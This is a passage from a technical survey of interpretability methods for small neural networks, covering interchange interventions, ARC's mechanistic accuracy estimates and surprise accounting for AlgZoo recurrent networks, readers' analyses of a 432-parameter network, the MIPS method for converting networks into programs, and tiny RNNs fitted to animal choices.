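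The theorem applies only to networks that solve their task, but in the experiments flexible maps also succeeded on untrained networks. In a small feedforward network with random weights, the most flexible map reached a success rate of over 80% for an algorithm that compares two pairs of inputs. Another experiment used Pythia language models on sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Ana". A non-linear map reached 100% on versions with random weights at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, although only the two larger models learned the task when trained. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

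Sutter and colleagues did not test recurrent networks, and a recurrent network that has learned a finite automaton can violate one of their assumptions. The hand-built parity network ends in the same hidden state, (1,0), after reading 1, 0 and after reading 0, 1. One hypothesis is that it stores the first symbol and the parity of the remaining symbols separately. An intervention to test this would replace the stored first symbol in each run with the one from a run that read 0, 0. If the hypothesis is right, the network should then output "even" for the run that read 1, 0 and "odd" for the run that read 0, 1. But both runs have the same hidden state and receive the same replacement, so no map, however flexible, can produce both outputs.

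Trained networks usually merge histories only approximately. The hidden states for two merged histories might differ by a ten-thousandth, and in exact arithmetic a flexible map could still exploit the difference. Adding a little noise to the hidden states before each swap would make this much harder. If the swaps then still work for a true variable but not for the false one, the analyst can be more confident that the map relies on something the network can use.

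### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Simple maps don't guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) listed the possible explanations of a feedforward network with two hidden layers of three units each. The network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each subnetwork had 535.8 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates.

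They also started with two different algorithms for XOR and searched for sets of units that could represent each algorithm's variables. Interchange interventions succeeded every time for 159 placements of these variables, including some for each algorithm. Across many such networks, the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two to five units. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement.

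XOR is an extreme case because it has only four distinct inputs, apart from some added noise, so an explanation has to agree with the network in very few cases. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as gates were added, up to four. A recurrent network allows far more tests, because the analyst can swap activations at any step and continue with many different sequences. These tests should rule out many explanations that would pass on XOR, although nobody in these studies counted how many remain.

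Longer continuations can't separate explanations that make identical predictions. In the parity network, one hypothesis might be that the hidden state stores parity, and another that it stores the full count of 1s and the readout reports whether the count is odd. Swapping the whole hidden state between runs always confirms both, because the count affects the outputs only through its parity. Probing can separate them here, because the network has only three reachable hidden states and (1,0) occurs after one, three or five 1s, so no probe can recover the count. Grant and colleagues accept a limit of this kind and don't try to distinguish causally equivalent programs.

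Some researchers doubt that an explanation needs to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over distributed alignment search. Critics argued that a swap can activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent the network's mechanism. Defenders replied that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the network. This reply is adequate if the goal is to change a network's outputs, but less satisfactory if the goal is to identify which structure training produced, because two incompatible accounts of that structure can't both be right.

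### Restricting the map and testing new cases

Restricting the map to a rotation restores some of the test's value as evidence, because a rotation can't compute the algorithm by itself. A rotation also has far fewer independent angles in a smaller network. For d hidden units there are d(d − 1)/2, which is 8,128 for 128 units, 120 for 16 units and one for two units. In a two-unit Elman network, the analyst can try every angle and plot the success rate, so there is little danger of mistaking a map that works by chance for a real match.

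Allowing only linear maps can also exclude a correct explanation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols using clearly non-linear "onion" representations. A failed rotation is therefore evidence against a linearly encoded variable, but the network may still encode the variable in another form. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect a linear code. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow to get a higher success rate.

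Testing the map on new cases is a more general safeguard. Sutter and colleagues fitted a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. Its success rate was low, although the same approach had seemed perfect when the names overlapped. The map had depended on particular names instead of representing a general variable for sentence structure.

Grant and colleagues tested their rotations on new swaps, but only over the range of quantities used for fitting. A harder test would fit the rotation on counts from 1 to 10 and then swap counts from 11 to 20. If the network stores Count along a single direction, the rotation should still work, apart from the gradual errors at large counts, whereas a map that had memorised ten separate hidden states would fail. The analyst could run the same test on untrained networks with the same architecture, and on a control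 version in which the map must match each count to a randomly chosen number of responses. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues extended Hewitt and Liang's control to interventions in 2024.

The analyst should also test the part of the hidden state that the explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues argue that an explanation should justify such omissions causally. For Count and Phase, this means swapping all the remaining directions between two runs and checking that the network still produces the same number of responses as it would without the swap. If the number changes, those directions also affect the count, and the explanation is incomplete.

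## Explaining the smallest networks from their weights

An explanation can pass every interchange intervention test an analyst tries and still fail to predict some of the network's errors. ARC therefore uses a stricter standard, in which an explanation is a mechanistic estimate of the network's performance, deduced from the weights instead of from sample runs. ARC published AlgZoo as a set of test cases for this standard. Its models fall into four families, one for each task, and ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

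For the sequence 0.3, 1.2, 0.5, the right answer is the third position. A network with d hidden units and sequences of n numbers computes:

```
h(0)   = 0
h(t)   = ReLU( U h(t−1) + w x(t) )     for t = 1 to n
scores = V h(n)
```

Here w holds the d input weights and V is the n × d readout. The network's answer is the position with the highest score. There are no biases, so the network has d² + d + nd parameters. ARC describes three of these networks in detail, and measures their accuracy on numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution:

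| Hidden units | Sequence length | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | not fully understood |

### Two yardsticks for an estimate

A mechanistic estimate can be nearly worthless. Without looking at the weights, an analyst could estimate that a network choosing among ten positions is 10% accurate. ARC judges the quality of an estimate in two ways.

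One way to test a mechanistic method for estimating a network's accuracy is to compare its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network has accuracy p, running it on N random inputs gives an estimate with a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For the 432-parameter network and 10,000 inputs, that is about 0.2 percentage points. Each run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so the mechanistic method would have to get equally close using about 29 million multiplications in total. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many networks. These can be trained separately or made by adding noise to the weights of one network.

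ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always at least match sampling if given suitable advice about the network's structure, and calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that it reoriented its research around matching sampling in 2025 because this goal was more concrete than earlier ones.

The other yardstick is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduces. It measures in bits how surprising the network's behaviour is to someone who has the explanation:

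```
total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation
```

The result of a yes/no check has one bit of surprise if both answers were equally likely. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 settings of its eight inputs. With no explanation, each output has one bit of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, reduces this to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits per output.

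| What the analyst has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| the last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| the NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| every AND in one half is also an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The last row is enough to explain the whole circuit. One half computes the exact negation of the other, and the OR of a statement and its negation is always true.

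ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. Under this rule, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of a network that has memorised its answers, provided no other explanation has lower total surprise.

ARC accepts a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy in place of a proof. The estimate may assume that the network's parts don't interact until someone points out that they do, so further findings can overturn it. A proof would have to allow for the worst case of every interaction, which ARC thinks is unworkable for large networks.

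### The 10-parameter network

The smallest network gets about one pair of numbers in 13,000 wrong. ARC starts by rescaling its two units so that their input weights are exactly +1 and −1, which leaves the outputs unchanged. The recurrent weights then have this form:

```
U = ( −a    b )        a and e between 0 and 1
    (  c   −e )        b and c at least 1
```

Let x be the first number and y the second, and let D be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. The signs of the readout weights give D = q·h2 − p·h1, where p and q are positive. If x is positive, the hidden state after the first step is (x, 0). After the second step, h1 = ReLU(y − ax) and h2 = ReLU(cx − y), so there are three cases:

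```
y < ax:          D = q (cx − y)                    positive
ax < y < cx:     D = (qc + pa) x − (q + p) y       sign depends on x and y
y > cx:          D = −p (y − ax)                   negative
```

In the first case, y is smaller than x, so the second position is correct and D is positive, as it should be. In the third case, y is larger and D is correctly negative. The network can make errors only in the middle case, where the two coefficients, qc + pa and q + p, must be equal for it to get every pair right. In the trained network they are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. The same argument works when x is negative.

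The error rate follows from geometry. On a plot of y against x, the network's boundary should be the diagonal y = x, but the mismatch tilts it slightly. Changing the slope of a diagonal line by 1/2,048 rotates it by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The errors lie in two thin wedges between the correct and tilted lines, one for positive x and one for negative x, which together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian. Pairs of standard normal numbers are equally likely to lie in every direction from the origin, so the error rate is this total angle divided by 2π, or about 1 in 12,900. ARC reports that this is very close to the measured rate, and that sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

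The surprise accounting goes as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| signs of all 10 parameters | 10 |
| whether each of the 4 recurrent weights is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| which coefficient is larger in each of the 4 outer regions | 4 |
| near-equality of the coefficients in the 2 middle regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| **Total** | **40** |

The derivation above suggests the total could be lower. In the first case, the ratio of the two coefficients is c, so knowing that c is at least 1 is enough to tell which is larger. The same is true in the other three outer regions, which would reduce the total to 36 bits. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that produced the network, since training probably had to make the middle coefficients almost equal. Nobody has measured that amount of optimisation directly, so the claim of full understanding depends partly on judgement.

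The analysis also shows how to improve the network. If a, b, c and e all equal 1, the middle regions disappear. With readout weights of +1 and −1, D is then exactly 2(x − y), and the network's answer is always correct.

### From 32 parameters to 432

Going through the regions one by one takes too much computation by ARC's standard, even for the 32-parameter network. ARC's researchers found approximate symmetries that let them treat similar regions together. They produced two mechanistic estimates of the network's accuracy, which roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The two estimates use different symmetries and so need different amounts of computation. ARC is less sure that this amounts to full understanding, but the analysis led to a hand-built network with 99.99% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for the trained one.

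The 432-parameter network applies a ReLU to 16 units at each of 10 steps. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, which gives up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, although most can't occur. The number that can occur still grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so an explanation that covered each one separately would contain far more bits than the weights. ARC therefore looked for groups of neurons that compute something recognizable.

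### A running maximum in two neurons

Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost no input from the other 14 neurons. After rescaling, and with weights rounded to the nearest whole number, their update rule is as follows, with the old values on the right:

```
h2 = ReLU( h2 + h4 )
h4 = ReLU( x − h2 − h4 )
```

Let m be the old sum h2 + h4. It is never negative, because both terms are outputs of a ReLU, so the new h2 is m. The new h4 is ReLU(x − m), which is the amount by which x exceeds m, or zero if it doesn't. In other words, it equals max(x, m) − m. The new sum is therefore:

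```
h2 + h4 = m + max(x, m) − m = max(x, m)
```

Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds any increase due to the latest number. Both neurons start at zero, so their sum is always the largest of zero and the numbers read so far.

| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Neither neuron alone equals the maximum so far at every step. Someone who searched the activations for a single "maximum neuron" would therefore miss the mechanism, which is immediately visible in the weights.

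### Maxima that leave one number out

Three more neurons depend mainly on these two and on each other:

```
h6 = ReLU( h2 − x )
h7 = ReLU( h2 + h4 − x )
h1 = ReLU( h2 + h4 + h6 − h7 − x )
```

All three can be worked out with the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. For neuron 7, a is the old maximum and b is the latest number, so its new value is the maximum of all the numbers minus the latest one. Neuron 6 uses only the old h2, which does not yet include the previous number, so its value is the maximum of all the numbers except the previous one, minus the latest number.

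Neuron 1 goes back one step further. The old h6 and h7 have both subtracted the same number, so it cancels in h6 − h7. Adding the old maximum, h2 + h4, leaves the maximum of the earlier numbers without the one two steps before x. The new h1 is thus the maximum of everything except that number, minus x. After 0.3, 1.2 and 0.5, the values are:

| Neuron | Value | Value plus the latest number, 0.5 | Meaning |
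|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.7 | 1.2 | maximum of all three |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | maximum without 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | maximum without 0.3 |

Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then falls to the second-largest. Here, leaving out 1.2 lowers it to 0.5, the number the network has to locate. ARC's hand-built network for sequences of ten numbers uses 22 hidden neurons to compute all ten such maxima, and it is 99% accurate.

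### Why the features are not yet an explanation

ARC still calls its account of the 432-parameter network incomplete. It covers 5 of the 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have denser connections. The hand-built network shows that leave-one-out maxima can solve the task, but ARC has not matched most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one. The derivations treat the weights as whole numbers, and the resulting errors grow as the features become more complex. For example, if neuron 2's weight to itself were 0.98 instead of 1, a maximum that arrived first would have shrunk by about 15% by the tenth step.

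The features predict one kind of error. Every maximum in the derivation includes zero, so when fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, no leave-one-out maximum can equal the second-largest number. This happens in 11 of every 1,024 sequences, or 1.1%, and may account for many of the hand-built network's errors. But even if the trained network failed on every such sequence, they would make up less than a quarter of its errors, because it is wrong in 4.7% of cases.

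Most researchers who explain recurrent networks aim for less than ARC's standard. The Count swaps of Grant and colleagues, for example, are evidence that a network uses the Count variable, but they don't give the network's error rate. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) describes how a recurrent network plans in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto goals. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. At obstacles, negative values spread back along a path and prune its last few steps, so that another plan can emerge. This account identifies parts of the network and describes what they do in familiar terms, but to meet ARC's standard it would also have to include how often the network succeeds.

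In a later personal overview of ARC's research, an ARC researcher explains that "mechanistic" is meant strictly, so an analyst may not assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, even for a single component. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sample inputs, the analyst has to derive the correlation from the weights. The researcher admits that ARC has no clear definition of the term. This rule excludes almost all the evidence from probes, PCA and interchange interventions, because these methods depend on recorded runs.

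Such a strict rule suits ARC's purpose of estimating the probability of rare failures that may never appear in a sample. It is both too strict and too lenient for judging whether training produces structure that a person can understand. It rejects good causal evidence that a network uses a running maximum, and it could accept a long calculation that nobody can follow, as long as the calculation gives an accurate estimate with little compute. ARC acknowledges this, describing its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not as interpretability. The predicted error rate still usefully supplements other evidence, because an account based on the right features can easily leave most of the errors unexplained.

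ARC has posed an open challenge to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and says it would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo models a major breakthrough. The ARC post reports no solution. The later overview says ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to turn a network's structure into a better estimate.

Progress has been greater for networks without learned structure. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of feedforward networks with random weights by passing an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of individual inputs. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. The method first assumes that activations are roughly Gaussian,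 then corrects for the simplest deviations, but training can make more complicated deviations important. A 16-unit recurrent network is also narrow and uses the same weights at every step, so the method might not work well on one even before training.

### Readers' analyses of the 432-parameter network

Some readers attempted the challenge in the comments on ARC's post. Their work has not been peer reviewed, but it covers neurons and behaviour that ARC's account leaves out.

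One commenter on the ARC post studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The commenter fitted the input that each neuron receives from the hidden state with a regression on two quantities, the largest number so far, M, and the second-largest so far, S:

```
recurrent input ≈ a(δ) · M + b(δ) · max(S, 0)
```

The coefficients a and b depend on δ, the number of steps since the largest number arrived. The regression explained 99.2% of the variation overall and about 95% in some subsets. The commenter described the fit as far from a complete explanation because it does not show how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

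ARC's rounded weights imply values for three of the four sets of coefficients. Neuron 7 receives h2 + h4, which is always M if any number so far is positive, so its coefficients (a, b) should be (1, 0) for every δ. Neuron 6 receives only h2, the maximum before the latest number. This is max(S, 0) when the largest number has just arrived and M otherwise, so neuron 6 should have (0, 1) at δ = 0 and (1, 0) afterwards. Neuron 1 should have (0, 1) only at δ = 1. Comparing these values with the fitted ones would test both accounts, and any difference would show how much the rounding matters.

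Another commenter, Martin Keane, set all the inputs except the two largest to zero and found that the network's accuracy rose to 100%. The network's errors therefore depend on the other eight numbers, so an account based only on inputs with two non-zero numbers can't predict the 4.7% error rate. Keane also found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, which suggests that the five neurons ARC explained are only part of the mechanism.

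Keane's later comments describe a position code. The hidden state follows a spiral over time, and the readout converts its angle into a position. This main spiral is the same whether the largest or the second-largest number comes first. A correction about a quarter as large then separates the two orders:

```
h(largest first) = h(second-largest first) + f(m) − f(s)
```

Here m and s are the positions of the largest and second-largest numbers. In response, ARC asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate, noting that this would require deriving the correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

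Keane then tried a route closer to the weights. Once it is known which ReLUs are active at a step, that step is a linear map. All the steps after the second non-zero number can then be multiplied together into a single matrix:

```
h(final) = D(k) U · ... · D(2) U · D(1) U · h
```

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. Each pair of positions has a different combined map. Three directions accounted for 94% to 98% of the variance in the scores when the largest number came first, and a single direction accounted for 87% to 93% when the second-largest came first. These maps greatly simplify the network, but a mechanistic estimate would also need to predict which neurons are active for ordinary inputs, where all ten numbers can change the pattern.

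### Does the spiral survive a null model?

A random walk plotted on its first two principal components gives only an arc, so a spiral that goes round more than once over ten positions would rule out a random walk as the explanation. But random recurrent weights can also produce spirals, and Keane's comments do not include a comparison with untrained networks, so the shape alone is not evidence of learning.

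The architecture also makes an angular code likely. Because the network has no biases, doubling every input doubles the hidden state and all the scores, which leaves the answer unchanged. The answer therefore depends only on the direction of the hidden state. If the part of the hidden state that affects the scores lies almost in a plane, its direction is an angle, and each of the ten positions must have its own range of angles. A trained network with such a low-dimensional code would have to use something like Keane's phase wheel.

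There is better evidence that the angle matters to the output, because the readout converts it into position scores. A more direct test would be to rotate the final hidden state within the plane by the angle between two neighbouring positions and check whether the network's answer moves by one position. If it does for most positions, the spiral is part of the mechanism, even if an untrained network has a similar one.

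### Converting networks into programs

Some small networks can be rewritten as short computer programs. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this with a method called MIPS. Its recurrent networks are more flexible than Elman networks, since both the update and the readout can be small feedforward networks. MIPS works in four stages:

1. Search for the smallest network that learns the task. For each size it tries, MIPS trains five networks from different random starts, and it accepts the size if at least one makes no mistakes on a test batch.
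2. Simplify the weights without changing what the network computes.
3. Replace the hidden states with bits or whole numbers.
4. Find the shortest formulas that describe how these values change, and insert them into a Python program that loops over the input.

The second stage is necessary because the weights of a trained network usually look random. If the update is linear, any invertible matrix A gives an equivalent network with different weights:

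```
h' = A h     U' = A U A⁻¹     W' = A W     b' = A b     V' = V A⁻¹
```

MIPS chooses an A that makes U as close to diagonal as possible, so that the hidden dimensions interact little with each other. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

For the third stage, MIPS looks for clusters or a regular grid. In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters, which correspond to two bits, the output digit and the carry. If x and y are the next digits, the rule for this task is:

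```
s      = x + y + carry
output = 1 if s is odd, otherwise 0
carry  = 1 if s is at least 2, otherwise 0
```

To match each cluster to a combination of bits, MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Four clusters have 24 assignments and eight have 40,320, but sixteen have about 21 trillion, so this search works only when there are very few bits.

Whole numbers appear as evenly spaced points. If a hidden unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the values are 1.5n + 0.2, where n is the integer represented (1, 2, 4 or 5). In a task called Sum_Last2, the hidden states formed a two-dimensional grid that represents a pair of integers.

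Part of this structure comes from the inputs. If a network's update is linear and its inputs are whole numbers, its hidden states are weighted sums of whole numbers even before training. But in a random two-unit network, the effects of old inputs usually fade gradually, so they would fill the gaps in a two-dimensional grid. A clean grid requires old inputs to have almost no effect on the hidden state, and this is a more plausible sign of training than the even spacing.

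MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given example inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo is a language model from early 2024, so the comparison is now dated.

The success rate covers only tasks that the networks learned with 100% accuracy, because Michaud and colleagues removed the rest. They also selected the smallest network that worked. An ordinary trained network with spare units, or one that makes occasional mistakes, would probably be harder to convert. MIPS could not be applied directly to ARC's 432-parameter network, which takes real numbers as input, so it has no finite set of hidden states to tabulate.

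A correct program is stronger evidence than a matching automaton if its variables correspond to clusters or grid points in the hidden state, as they do here. A causal test is still needed to check whether moving the addition network's hidden state to the cluster with the same output digit and the opposite carry changes the next digit as the program predicts. Similar work has since begun on other architectures. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) converts transformers into programs in RASP, a language designed to match their operations.

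### Tiny networks fitted to choices

Psychologists and neuroscientists use very small recurrent networks to describe how an animal or person learns. The traditional method is to write down a learning rule, fit its parameters to recorded choices, and revise the rule if it misses something important. Li, Benna and Mattar (2025) argue in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* that revising the rule by hand is prone to researchers' subjective judgments. They instead trained networks to predict the recorded choices, so that the learning rule would come from the data.

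Networks with one to four units often predicted choices better than classical cognitive models did. According to Li and colleagues, they also predicted the choices of individual animals and humans as well as larger networks did across six well-studied reward-learning tasks. If a two-unit network predicts as well as a much larger one, an analyst can study the smaller network without losing much accuracy.

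At this size, a graph can show the whole mechanism. Suppose an animal repeatedly decides whether to press a lever, and a one-unit network keeps a single number v for how good the lever seems. A standard learning rule moves v a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome, which is 1 for a reward and 0 for none. With a fraction of 0.2, the rule is:

```
after a reward:      new v = 0.8 v + 0.2
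after no reward:     new v = 0.8 v
```

Plotting the new v against the old one gives two parallel straight lines. A trained one-unit network also has one curve for each possible input, but training can bend the curves or give them different slopes. If the curve after a reward is flatter than the curve after no reward, the old value has less effect on the new one after a reward. With two units, the graph becomes a plane with one arrow per input at each point. Both graphs show the network's state without projection, which avoids the distortions of PCA and t-SNE.

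The number of units limits what a network can store, and researchers can add other constraints. They can penalise the amount of information each unit carries from one trial to the next, or limit which inputs affect which unit. A penalised unit should stay active only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. These constraints make networks easier to interpret, but they also favour separate variables whether or not the animal's brain has them.

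A one-unit network is easy to explain from its weights, but it may not have learned the animal's strategy. Two learning rules can predict almost the same choices, and the best-fitting network may differ from one random start to the next. As a control, the analyst can simulate as many choices from a known learning rule as there are in the real data, fit the network to them, and check whether its curves match that rule. Repeating this with several rules and random starts shows which differences between curves are detectable with that much data.
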